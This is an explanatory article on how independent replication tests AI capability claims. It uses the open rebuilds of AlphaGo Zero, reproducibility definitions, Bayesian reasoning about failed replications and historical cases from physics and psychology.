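# Independent replication as a check on AI capability claims

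## What it means to replicate an AI result

Independent replication is an attempt by people outside the original team to obtain the same result. In artificial intelligence (AI), the result is usually a computer system that can do something new, such as beat a champion at a game or predict the shape of a protein. Often only the laboratory that built the system can run it, so outsiders who want to check the claim have to work from what the laboratory has published.

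On October 18, 2017, Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, announced a program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself, with no human games to study. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, reported that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind published a paper on the method and a set of game records but did not release the program. Gian-Carlo Pascutto, a Belgian engineer who barely played Go, used the paper to write his own version, Leela Zero. On the project page, he estimated that repeating DeepMind's training on ordinary hardware would take about 1,700 years, so he asked for help. From November 10 about 500 people a day lent their computers to the effort, according to Xinhua's *One man's Go program looks to remake AlphaGo Zero* (2018), and by the following April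 the program was beating Chinese professionals. In an interview with the European Go Federation, *Gian-Carlo Pascutto* (2018), he said he had originally wanted to show that a distributed effort could repeat the work, to "see if their results were reproducible."

Whether they were depends on which part of DeepMind's result one means.

### The parts of a result

AlphaGo Zero uses a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic that turns an input into an output. The input is the position of the stones, and the output is a score for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The arithmetic contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. During training, a program compares the output with a target, shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over a very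 large number of examples. AlphaGo Zero made its own examples by playing against itself, combining the network with a search through possible continuations. It then adjusted the weights so that the network's move scores came closer to those from the search and its estimate of the winner came closer to the actual result, and used the improved network to play the next games.

Hyperparameters are settings that the developers choose and training does not change, such as the learning rate, which sets how large each correction is. Training a leading system can also take an amount of calculation, called compute, that is unavailable to almost everyone except its developers.

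Finally, someone has to measure the trained system's performance. For a Go program, that means playing matches with a stated opponent, time per move and number of games. In most of AI, it means running a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for scoring and comparing systems. The score also needs a baseline, the existing method that the new one is compared with. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 score is impressive because its opponent had beaten Lee Sedol; the same score against a weak program would mean very little.

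An AI result consists of a description of the method, the code, the training data, the weights, the hyperparameters, the compute and the test procedure. A laboratory can publish or withhold each of these separately, and its choice determines which checks outsiders can make. DeepMind published a description of AlphaGo Zero but kept the code and weights, so others could rebuild the system but could not play against it. Developers who release a model for download tend to publish the weights but withhold some of what is needed to retrain it, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model but cannot repeat its training from the release. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components of a complete release, from raw datasets to the code for the tests, and observes that the norm is to release the network's design and final weights.

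Even an AI system labeled "open source" may not come with its training data. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI requires the weights, the complete training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system," but it allows for training data that the developer cannot share.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) describes how different missing materials hinder an outsider trying to replicate a result. Without code, or at least a step-by-step outline of the algorithm, the outsider has to guess what the authors did. Without the data, or the split between training and test data, the outsider needs time and compute to find a substitute that gives comparable numbers. Without the hyperparameters, the outsider has to search for settings that work. If nobody recorded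 the hardware and software, differences between machines can shift the scores enough to reverse a conclusion when the margin over the baseline is small.

### Rerun, reimplementation and outside test

Outsiders can check a result in three ways, which differ in how much of the original they keep.

| Kind of replication | What outsiders work from | What stays fixed | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original code, with its data or weights | Method, code, hyperparameters, test procedure | The people, usually the machines, sometimes the random choices made in training |
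| Reimplementation | The published description | The method as described, and the test as far as outsiders can copy it | Code, weights, hardware, often the training data, and every detail the description leaves out |
| Outside test | The original system, through released weights or paid access | The trained system | The testers, and often the test problems and conditions |

A rerun can expose misreported numbers, or a result that appears only on the laboratory's own machines. It requires little of the person doing it, which the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, an early advocate of publishing research software, considered a virtue. Once the code is available, he wrote, "a clerk can do it" (quoted in Plesser, 2018, *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*). But a mistake in the code recurs every time the code runs. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, therefore dismisses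 running the same program on the same hardware, which means only that "someone else pushes a button." Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, similarly argue that a rerun adds real support only if the outsiders also examine whether the code does what the paper describes.

A rerun also does not always produce the same numbers. If it includes training, the results can vary by chance, because training begins from random weights and usually takes its examples in random order. Desai and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained one small network, LeNet5, sixteen times with the same hyperparameters. The accuracy of the trained networks ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%. A laboratory that reported only its best run would mislead readers about the method, even if it reported that run accurately.

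Reimplementation avoids carrying over mistakes in the original code, and it also tests the paper's description of the method. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) argues that a scientifically complete paper should be reproducible without the authors' code, since a failure to do so may point to a poor explanation, a missing detail or a mismatch between what the authors wrote and what they ran. To keep his own attempts independent, he excluded any paper whose code he had seen before he succeeded in reproducing it.

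Raff also had to decide what counts as success, because a new implementation almost never matches the old numbers exactly. His main rule was that his code had to confirm at least 75% of a paper's claims. Where authors claimed a very large speedup, he required only the right order of magnitude, so a 300-fold speedup was enough to confirm a claim of 700-fold. As a last resort, he accepted results within 10% of the published figures. These thresholds are sensible, but one researcher chose them, and a stricter judge would pass fewer papers.

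A reimplementation is rarely a perfect copy of the method either. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes Facebook's rebuild of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, and tabulates what DeepMind's papers left unspecified. One missing detail was the constant that balances moves the network suggests against moves that have already done well in the search, which the Facebook team set to 1.5. The AlphaZero paper also omitted how many recent games the training program drew on, so the team used the figure of 500,000 from the AlphaGo Zero paper. Pascutto made one deliberate change. DeepMind's network received 17 grids of information about the board, arranged in a way that made the edge slightly easier to detect when playing black, and he added an eighteenth to correct the imbalance.

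In an outside test, the testers measure the laboratory's own system instead of rebuilding it, often on problems the laboratory did not choose. They don't need to know how the developers made the system, so they learn little about whether the published method would produce it. If they download the weights and repeat the laboratory's benchmark with the laboratory's code, the outside test is the same as a rerun. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) points out that a company selling access to a language model can change the model between the original measurement and the check, so the original system may no longer exist.

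### Gundersen's definition and the quarrel over words

The most widely used definition of reproducibility in AI research comes from the computer scientist Odd Erik Gundersen. He calls an experiment reproducible if independent investigators, working from whatever documentation the original team has released, arrive at the conclusions that team reached. The investigators must be independent because a team that repeats its own experiment shows only what Gundersen calls repeatability. They must also reach the same conclusions as the original team, though their numbers can differ.

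He grades reproductions on two scales. One records what documentation the outsiders had:

- R1: text only
- R2: text and code
- R3: text and data
- R4: text, code and data

The other scale measures how closely the repeat agrees with the original. An experiment is outcome reproducible if the repeat yields the same raw output, such as the same label for every test image. It is analysis reproducible if the output differs but the same analysis still leads to the same conclusion. It is interpretation reproducible if both the output and the analysis differ but the conclusion is the same. Gundersen combines the two scales in a short code, where OR4 means identical output from the full set of materials and IR1 means the same conclusion from the text alone.

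Leela Zero was an R1 attempt because Pascutto had only DeepMind's paper to work from. No two training runs of this kind produce the same games, so the replication could agree with the original at most at the level of interpretation, by supporting the same conclusion that self-play is enough for superhuman Go.

On the R scale, more documentation makes a successful repeat easier but less general. A success with the same code and data supports the conclusion only for that code and those data, while a success from text alone shows that the conclusion does not depend on one team's programming. IR1 is therefore the most general grade in Gundersen's account, although its loose standard of agreement may make it look like the weakest. An outside test with new problems is not on the scale, because it does not repeat the original experiment. Gundersen would call it corroboration, the support of a hypothesis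 by a new and different experiment.

Neither Gundersen nor Coakley and colleagues distinguish between "reproduce" and "replicate." Many other authors do, but in opposite ways. In the usage that Plesser traces to Claerbout, reproducing a result means running the original software on the original data, and replicating it means writing new software from the published description. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed, used the words the other way round until 2020. It then swapped the two definitions to match other sciences (ACM, *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020) but did not change the old badges. So a "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 means that another team got the result with the authors' own materials, while one from 2021 means that the other team used independently developed materials.

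Some checks fit neither of ACM's two categories. *AI-Assisted Computational Reproducibility on the FABRIC Testbed* (2026) places attempts to run published code on different machines somewhere between the two. A reader who sees "we reproduced the result" in an AI paper has to look up whether the team ran the original code, wrote new code, or tested the finished system.

### Four claims in one announcement

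Announcements like DeepMind's contain several claims, and a check can support one without providing evidence for the others. The method claim is that a described procedure produces a certain ability. In this case, the claim is that a network that starts from random weights and learns only from its own games becomes superhuman at Go. The system claim is about one trained program, the AlphaGo Zero that beat its predecessor 100–0. Developers usually also make claims about why the method works and how much the AI did without people.

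Leela Zero is mainly evidence for the claim about the method. Its wins over professionals showed that the published method produces very strong play when other people implement it with different code and hardware. Those wins could not confirm that DeepMind's match ended 100–0, because nobody outside the company had the program that played it, and a rebuilt network has its own weights and strength. Outsiders' evidence for the score is DeepMind's report and any games it chose to release.

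Sometimes other researchers can test a trained model but can't repeat the procedure that made it. In 2018, an early version of Facebook's ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Tian and colleagues had changed the code while that version was training, and they state that the model is not reproducible. They did publish its weights, so anyone can test how well it plays.

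Silver and Hassabis attributed most of AlphaGo Zero's strength to its new learning algorithm. But the program also used one network where earlier versions had used two, and it did without their hand-designed descriptions of the board. A faithful rebuild copies all of these changes together, so its success cannot show which of them mattered. To find out, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or change one part of the system and measure how much strength it loses. Outsiders who have rebuilt a system can do this, and Tian's team did a good deal of it, but it is a further experiment that takes more compute.

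How much the AI did without people is even harder to check by rebuilding the system. One part, that training used no human games, belongs to the method claim, and Leela Zero also used none. But people designed the network, chose the hyperparameters and decided when to intervene. In the main ELF OpenGo run, the team twice stopped training and restarted it, each time with a lower learning rate. Pascutto's volunteers started from a finished method, so they could not learn how many designs DeepMind's engineers had tried and abandoned, which only DeepMind's own records could show.

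## How much a successful or failed replication should change belief

Leela Zero's wins made DeepMind's claim about its method more believable. If Pascutto's volunteers had instead ended up with a weak program after the same months of computing, the claim could have been false or they could have made a mistake. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much each outcome should change belief in the claim.

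The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.75, for example, is odds of 3 to 1. After someone tries to replicate the result:

odds after = odds before × (chance of this outcome if the claim is true ÷ chance of this outcome if the claim is false)

The fraction in brackets is called the likelihood ratio. The further it is from 1, the more the outcome counts.

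### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an outsider gives a laboratory's claim about a method a probability of 0.70, or odds of about 2.33, before anyone tries to rebuild the system. If the claim is true, a rebuild succeeds with probability 0.60. The rest of the time, the rebuilders run out of compute, misread the paper or write a bug they never find. If the claim is false, a rebuild still appears to succeed with probability 0.05, perhaps because the test is too easy or because the rebuilders add an improvement that produces the result.

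A successful replication multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 12 (0.60/0.05) and raises the probability to about 0.97. A failed replication multiplies the odds by about 0.42 (0.40/0.95) and lowers the probability to about 0.50.

Suppose the laboratory withholds some hyperparameters and a data preparation step, so that outsiders can replicate a true claim only 20% of the time. A successful replication then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 4, and a failed one multiplies them by about 0.84.

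| What the laboratory publishes | Rebuild succeeds if claim is true | Rebuild succeeds if claim is false | Belief after a success | Belief after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full description | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Key details withheld | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

Secrecy weakens failed replications as evidence far more than successful ones, because people working from an incomplete description would probably fail even if the claim were true. With these numbers, it takes about five independent failures without the details to lower belief as much as one failure with them. A false claim can therefore remain credible after many failed attempts. But secrecy also makes the laboratory less likely to have its claim confirmed, since the overall chance that a rebuild succeeds drops from about 44% to 16%.

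The chance of a false success matters too. Suppose the rebuilders borrow the laboratory's test code, which has an error that would let a false claim pass half the time. A success then raises belief only from 0.70 to 0.74, however complete the published description is.

In *Replication, falsification, and the crisis of confidence in social psychology*, Earp and Trafimow (2015) apply the same rule to someone who admires a researcher and starts with odds of 50 to 1 that the researcher's finding is true. One failed replication, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5, cuts the odds to 25 to 1. A second, less convincing failure, with a ratio of 0.8, cuts them to 20 to 1. After ten failures with ratios between 0.5 and 0.8, none of them decisive on its own, the odds are 0.54 to 1, and the admirer should think the finding nearly twice as likely to be false as true. In their account, a failure counts for more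 the more closely the attempt matches the original in every respect that matters.

These probabilities are rough estimates. The hardest to estimate is often the chance that a particular team would have succeeded if the claim were true. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that in some disputes scientists have no neutral way to determine that chance.

### The experimenters' regress

In the early 1970s, Collins visited laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a gas laser announced by a Canadian defence laboratory in 1970. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working one from written sources alone, though several had tried. Secrecy was part of the reason. A member of the Canadian laboratory told him that a published article shows you have done something but is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it." The laboratories that succeeded had visited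 or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one.

Even people who hid nothing could not pass on everything, because they didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory could not machine its electrodes to the fine tolerances it believed necessary, but an American laboratory used aluminium banister rail, which worked perfectly. Collins gave another example in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, but this made the wire to the top electrode too long and the laser would not work. People who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. Collins calls this know-how tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and contact and cannot fully write down.

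The laser builders knew when they had succeeded, because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. Collins's other main case had no such clear sign of success. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, was looking for gravitational waves, faint disturbances that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts, by measuring tiny vibrations in a large aluminium bar. In 1969 he claimed to be detecting about seven signals a day. Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* reports that six other experiments found nothing. Weber criticized all six, and some of his opponents also criticized five of them.

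The physicists needed a good detector to find out whether the waves were there, but they could not tell which detectors were good without already knowing whether the waves were there. Collins named this circle the experimenters' regress in his book *Changing Order* (1985). A failed replication may mean that the claim is false or that the replicator did the job badly, and the usual test of the replicator's work is whether it produces the expected result. In Bayesian terms, Weber and his critics disagreed about how likely the other detectors were to miss real waves, so the same six failures could reasonably change their beliefs by different amounts.

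When Collins asked physicists how they judged one another's experiments, their answers included the size and prestige of a scientist's university, and the scientist's nationality and style of presenting results. Collins argues that the results themselves were ambiguous, and that the dispute ended around 1975 because the physicist Richard Garwin published a blunt negative verdict and others followed.

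Allan Franklin, a philosopher of physics, replied that the critics had won on the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998), which he co-wrote, sets out his case. The critics calibrated their detectors by feeding in pulses of known energy and checking that they showed up. Weber's detector, with his method of analysis, could not pick up such pulses. The critics exchanged data and analysis programs, and also tried Weber's method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had admitted to a programming error that produced false coincidences between his two detectors.

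Collins answered that calibration assumes an artificial pulse affects the bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. One physicist at the time objected that a push at one end of the bar is different from a wave acting on all of it. Collins thinks Weber could have defended his claim for longer if he had rejected the calibration. Collins also says Franklin misread him, and that he never argued that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. When Franklin and Collins wrote about the case together in 2016, they still disagreed about historical method and the physicists' intentions, but no longer about deep principle.

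Franklin has the stronger argument about the Weber case. A detector that registers known pulses is less likely to be missing real waves, so its failure to find waves carries more weight. Collins's remaining point is that every such check rests on an assumption that a determined opponent can dispute.

But people can often test the disputed assumption as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reproducibility of Scientific Results* describes a case studied by the philosopher Uljana Feest. Frances Rauscher had reported that listening to Mozart improved people's spatial abilities. When other psychologists failed to find the effect, she replied that they had tested the wrong kind of spatial ability. Her reply could have been an excuse, but it also narrowed her claim to one that others could test. Similarly, if an AI laboratory blames a failed rebuild on too little compute or a skipped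 training step, anyone with enough compute can fix the alleged problem and repeat the rebuild.

### How far AI escapes the regress

A rebuilt AI program is more like a laser than a gravitational-wave detector. People could see that Leela Zero worked when it beat professionals, without first deciding whether DeepMind's report was true. Collins wrote that in the laser's case "the circle was readily broken," because everyone agreed on what a working laser should do.

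Failed replications are harder to interpret than successful ones. People who rebuild a Go program can see that it plays badly, but not whether the method or their own code is at fault. With the laser, nobody doubted that the design could work, so a failure was blamed on the builder. Similarly, a failed rebuild counts somewhat less against an AI laboratory's claim if the laboratory has shown its system in public or lets outsiders use it, though a working system doesn't prove that the published method produced it. If the only evidence is the laboratory's own report, the failure could be due to either the method or the new code.

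A team rebuilding a system can narrow down whether a failure comes from its own mistakes. It can run its training code on a smaller problem with a known answer, or check that the code reproduces an established baseline. If the laboratory has released the weights, the team can load them into its own version of the network and compare the outputs with the original's, which separates mistakes in the network from mistakes in the training. A team that has rebuilt other systems from papers also has a track record independent of the current dispute. A failed replication deserves more weight if the team has passed checks like these.

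Published code makes much of the tacit knowledge explicit, since a program has to spell out every step the computer carries out, including steps the authors thought too trivial to mention. It may not record decisions people made during training.

The regress comes back when people disagree about the test itself. They may dispute the choice of baseline or whether the outside researchers ran the whole procedure, as in the long argument over Google's method for placing components on computer chips.

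### A test that counts either way

*What is replication?* (Nosek and Errington, 2020) defines a replication as a study "for which any outcome would be considered diagnostic evidence" about an earlier claim. A result that agrees with the claim must raise confidence in it and a result that disagrees must lower it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Nosek and Errington call the usual definition, repeating a study's procedure to see whether the finding recurs, "intuitive, easy to apply, and incorrect," because no repeat is ever exact and that definition doesn't specify which differences matter.

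Nosek and Errington think many studies would raise confidence in the original claim if they found the same effect, but would not lower it if they didn't. When a study uses very different methods and finds nothing, people conclude at most that the effect has limits. Nosek and Errington call such a study a test of generalizability, meaning how widely a finding applies.

The worked example shows a difficulty with this distinction. With a full description, a rebuild clearly meets both conditions. With key details withheld, a failure lowers belief only from 0.70 to 0.66, but the rebuild still technically qualifies. Under Bayes' rule, any study that meets the first condition must also meet the second at least slightly, because if success is more likely when the claim is true, failure is more likely when it is false. The definition therefore gives no clear cutoff unless someone decides how much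 a failure must lower belief.

It is better to ask before a replication attempt whether a failure would make the laboratory, or a neutral reader, less confident in the claim. If the laboratory says no because its paper leaves out too much, it concedes that failed replications based on the paper can hardly count against the claim. In that case, the lack of a refutation is almost no reason to believe the claim.

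Nosek and Errington want researchers to decide, before they know a replication's outcome, how much it should change their beliefs, because afterwards they may be tempted to accept the results they like and dismiss the rest as bad replications. They admit that this is not always possible. Otto Loewi won a Nobel Prize for experiments on frogs showing that nerves act by releasing chemicals, but he and others later failed to repeat the original result. Much later, scientists worked out that Loewi had used winter frogs and the failed attempts had used summer frogs, whose hearts respond differently. Researchers could not have committed in advance to a condition they didn't know about, and the same goes for a training setting whose importance the developers never noticed.

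### When several attempts count as one

Multiplying likelihood ratios, as Earp and Trafimow do, assumes that the attempts are independent: once we know whether the claim is true, knowing the outcome of one attempt doesn't help us predict the outcome of another. In the worked example with full details, three independent successes raise belief from 0.70 to more than 0.999, and three independent failures lower it to about 0.15. But if three teams run the same rebuilt code on the same test, so that they all succeed or all fail together, three successes raise belief only to 0.97 and three failures lower it only to 0.50, the same as a single attempt would. Real cases fall between these extremes, so several rebuilds that share a code base are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones.

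The philosopher Ian Hacking used microscopes to explain the value of independence. Biologists see the same pattern of dots in cells under ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes, which work on different principles and have different faults. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy comments that it would be a preposterous coincidence if such different instruments produced the same false pattern. Two separately written AI programs that produce the same result give similar reassurance, because their programmers are unlikely to have made the same mistake. But the programs may still share some code. Gundersen points out that most experiments depend on software that the investigators did not write, including the operating system and programming libraries, and a fault there can affect every team that uses it.

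Shared data can also make replication attempts less independent. If a benchmark contains wrong answers, or its problems have leaked into widely used training data, separate teams can get the same inflated score. A team that trains its model on the outputs of the original system, a practice called distillation, is even less independent, because its result depends on the system it is supposed to check.

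Earp and Trafimow endorse the view that a convincing replication should come from outside the original laboratory, because its members have an allegiance to the result. But the original authors know the procedure best, and their advice makes a faithful attempt more likely. The laser builders needed this help, and it did little to weaken the evidence, because a laser had to work to make a wall smoke, whoever helped build it. Help from the original authors is more worrying when it extends to choosing the test or deciding what counts as a pass.

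Replicators have their own incentives. A competitor may gain from a failed replication and stop looking for bugs too early, while volunteers who want a strong free Go program will keep going until they have one. Knowing the expected answer can also bias people who have no stake in it. Einstein and the physicist Wander de Haas stopped looking for errors in a measurement of the electron once their value matched their theory, and later measurements settled on a different value. Rebuilders usually know the published score and may debug hard only until they reach it, which makes a false success more likely.

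Truly independent replications can quickly establish even a very surprising claim. In 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller reported a material that conducted electricity without resistance at 35 kelvin, which accepted theory had ruled out. Laboratories around the world repeated the result, and the two won the Nobel Prize the next year.

### Failures that nobody reports

All these calculations assume that people hear about the failures. In the worked example with full details, one success and three independent failures leave belief at about 0.68, slightly below where it started. A reader who hears only about the success will put it at 0.97.

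Psychology provides the best evidence that such gaps are common. Its journals have long preferred new, positive findings, so researchers often leave failures unpublished. In a survey that Earp and Trafimow cite, 67% of psychologists admitted to selectively reporting studies that had "worked." Even researchers who try to publish a failure may struggle. In 2011, the psychologist Daryl Bem published experiments that appeared to show extrasensory perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, three independent attempts to repeat his results failed, and four journals, including the one that had published Bem, rejected the studies for lack of originality before a fifth accepted them.

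Teams that try and fail to rebuild an AI system have similar reasons not to report it. They have only a weak program to release, and they often cannot tell whether the method or their own work was to blame. Many probably give up without writing anything. Reporting can also be biased toward failures, because a failure to reproduce a famous laboratory's result attracts more attention than a routine confirmation of a minor paper. To correct for either bias, a reader would need to know how many teams had tried.

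## Go: open rebuilds of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

By 2019, programmers outside DeepMind had released at least seven open-source programs that learned Go using the method of AlphaGo Zero or its successor, AlphaZero. The programs included Leela Zero, Minigo, ELF OpenGo and KataGo. The programmers had DeepMind's papers but not its code or weights.

### How the algorithm works

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe AlphaGo Zero's algorithm in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For any board position, a neural network produces a probability for each of 362 moves (the 361 points of the board and a pass). It also produces a value, v, between −1 and 1, where 1 means a certain win for the player to move.

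AlphaGo Zero plays far better when it looks ahead than when it simply plays the most probable move. It looks ahead using Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations. Each pass starts at the current position and follows one move after another until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates the new position once, and the search adds that value to the running average of every move on the path. Go programmers call each pass a visit or a rollout. In its training games, AlphaGo Zero made 1,600 visits before each move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

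At each position on the path, the search follows the move *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c_puct × P(a) × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move *a*.
- P(a) is the probability that the network gave to *a*.
- N(a) is the number of times the search has already tried *a* from this position, and "total visits" adds up N for all the moves.
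- c_puct is a constant that sets how readily the search tries moves it has neglected.

In an invented example, a position has 100 visits. The search has tried move A 80 times, with an average value of 0.2, and the network gave it a probability of 0.5. It has tried move B 4 times, with an average value of 0.1 and a network probability of 0.1. If c_puct is 1.5, A scores about 0.29 and B scores 0.40, so the search tries B next. If c_puct is 0.3, A scores about 0.22 and B scores 0.16, so the search stays with A.

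Once the search has used all its visits, the program turns the visit counts into new move probabilities, π. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it picks each move at random according to these probabilities so that the games differ. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position so that every move has a chance of being tried. At the end of the game, the rules determine the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

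Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity, called the loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the network's prediction of the winner. The second term sums over all moves, with p(a) as the network's probability for move *a*, and is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. The last term discourages large weights, which helps prevent the network from memorizing particular games. In it, θ is the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares, and c is a small constant (0.0001). Each training step uses 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games.

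The search usually chooses better moves than the network alone. The network improves by learning to imitate the search, and the next search then starts from better probabilities. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced 4.9 million games this way. A separate 40-day run, using a network twice as deep, produced 29 million.

AlphaGo Zero also tested its new network after every 1,000 training steps. The network played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it in self-play only if it won more than 55% of them. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues presented in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, dropped this test and always used the latest network. It also stopped using the symmetry of the Go board, so that the same program could learn chess and shogi (Japanese chess). In Go, it won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero.

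AlphaZero trained on Go for 13 days, using 5,000 first-generation TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) to play the games and 16 second-generation TPUs to adjust the weights. Tian and colleagues at Facebook list 64 TPUs for adjusting the weights instead of 16. Silver and colleagues state in the AlphaZero paper that all their independent training runs reached similar strength. In Gundersen's terms, this is repeatability, since the same team did all the runs.

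### Elo ratings

DeepMind and the rebuilders report strength in Elo ratings, a scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess. The difference between two players' ratings, R, predicts how often one will beat the other:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of games, and a lead of 400 points about 91%. Turned around, the formula gives the rating gap from a match result:

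R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins ÷ A's losses)

An early version of ELF OpenGo beat Leela Zero 980 to 18. That score implies an Elo gap of 694 points, which Tian and colleagues round to 700.

In the AlphaGo Zero paper, Silver and colleagues print the formula with the number e, about 2.718, in place of 10, which gives different results. With e, a player with a 200-point lead would be expected to win only 62% of games, and a score of 980–18 would imply a gap of about 1,600 points. The e is probably a slip, because they also say that a 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, which fits the formula with 10.

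In the same paper, the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days has a rating of 5,185. AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, has a rating of 4,858, and the version that beat Lee Sedol has 3,739. With a 327-point lead over Master, AlphaGo Zero would be expected to win 87% of their games, and it won 89 in a 100-game match.

Ratings from a program's games against its own earlier versions can be misleading, because they keep rising as long as each network beats the one just before it, even if the new network would lose to an older one. Tian and colleagues found that these ratings also rise faster if one compares networks at shorter intervals. DeepMind's researchers included the matches against Lee Sedol and the European champion Fan Hui to tie their scale to human strength.

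### What DeepMind's papers left out

This table shows the main gaps that Tian and colleagues found in DeepMind's papers, next to ELF OpenGo's own settings.

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration constant (c_puct) | Not given | Not given | 1.5 |
| Virtual-loss constant | Not given | Not given | 1.0 |
| Recent games kept for training | 500,000 | Not given | 500,000 |
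| Self-play hardware | Not given | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run, but their paper does not give the value of the search constant c_puct. The rebuilders had to find their own. Facebook's team tried three values in shortened training runs and found that 1.5 worked best. KataGo, which Wu (2019) describes in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, uses 1.1 and is also very strong, so a rebuild does not need DeepMind's exact number.

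When a computer runs many visits at once, the search temporarily counts a loss against each move that a visit is already following, so that the visits don't all explore the same line. The virtual-loss constant sets the size of that loss. Facebook's team played versions of its program with different constants against the version with 1.0. The version with 0.5 won 49% of games, the version with 2.0 won 32%, and the version with 0.1 won 22%, a deficit of about 220 Elo points. A rebuilder who guessed the constant badly could therefore have ended up with a much weaker program and blamed the method.

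Other problems appeared only during training. Early in ELF OpenGo's run, the network overestimated White's chances, so the program resigned too many games as Black and the training data became less varied. The team fixed this by sampling equal numbers of Black and White wins. It also found that batch normalization, a standard component of the network, was using out-of-date averages, which weakened the program until the team changed how it calculated them. According to Wu, bugs also slowed Leela Zero's learning for the first 10% to 15% of its run. With less patience or fewer volunteers, that project could have failed without anyone reporting it.

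### The rebuilds

On the Leela Zero project page, Pascutto called his program a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of AlphaGo Zero. He expected it to be about as strong as the original if it could run DeepMind's weights on TPUs. Instead, the volunteers' computers generated new weights over several years, starting with small networks and ending with one as deep as AlphaGo Zero's largest.

Minigo, by Tom Madams, Andrew Jackson and others, is another open-source version. Tian and colleagues put its strength at about Leela Zero's level.

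ELF OpenGo had by far the most hardware of the open rebuilds. Facebook used 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to play about 20 million games and eight more to adjust the weights. The paper gives the training time as nine days in its introduction and about 16 days in a later passage. Its latest version explains that the whole run took about 16 days and the program reached superhuman strength after nine.

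David Wu developed KataGo at the trading firm Jane Street. It trained for 19 days on at most 28 GPUs, played 4.2 million games, and became stronger than ELF OpenGo's final version. In three 400-game matches under different time settings, KataGo won 239, 246 and 254 games, a lead of roughly 70 to 100 Elo points.

| Program | Hardware for the main run | Length of run |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | Self-play hardware not given; 64 GPUs to adjust weights | 3 days, and 40 days for the larger network |
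| AlphaZero (Go) | 5,000 TPUs for self-play; 16 TPUs to adjust weights | 13 days |
| Leela Zero | Volunteers' computers | Several years |
| ELF OpenGo | 2,000 GPUs for self-play; 8 GPUs to adjust weights | About 16 days |
| KataGo | At most 28 GPUs in total | 19 days |

Wu estimates that training took about 1.4 GPU-years for KataGo and about 74 for ELF OpenGo, roughly 50 times as much. He also estimated the computation each program's self-play required, a measure that depends less on the hardware. By that measure, ELF OpenGo again used about 50 times as much as KataGo, and Leela Zero about 10 times as much. He puts AlphaZero's training at about 41 TPU-years, or about three days on 5,000 TPUs. DeepMind's paper gives 13 days, which would be about 178 TPU-years on the same number of TPUs, so Wu's comparison may understate how much less computation KataGo used than AlphaZero.

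KataGo saved compute by departing from DeepMind's method. For example, its network also learns to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. A win or loss provides very little information about a long game, and these extra targets show which part of the board the network misjudged. KataGo also searches deeply on only a fraction of its moves during self-play, so it can finish more games. Its network also receives some Go-specific information that AlphaGo Zero had to infer from the stones.

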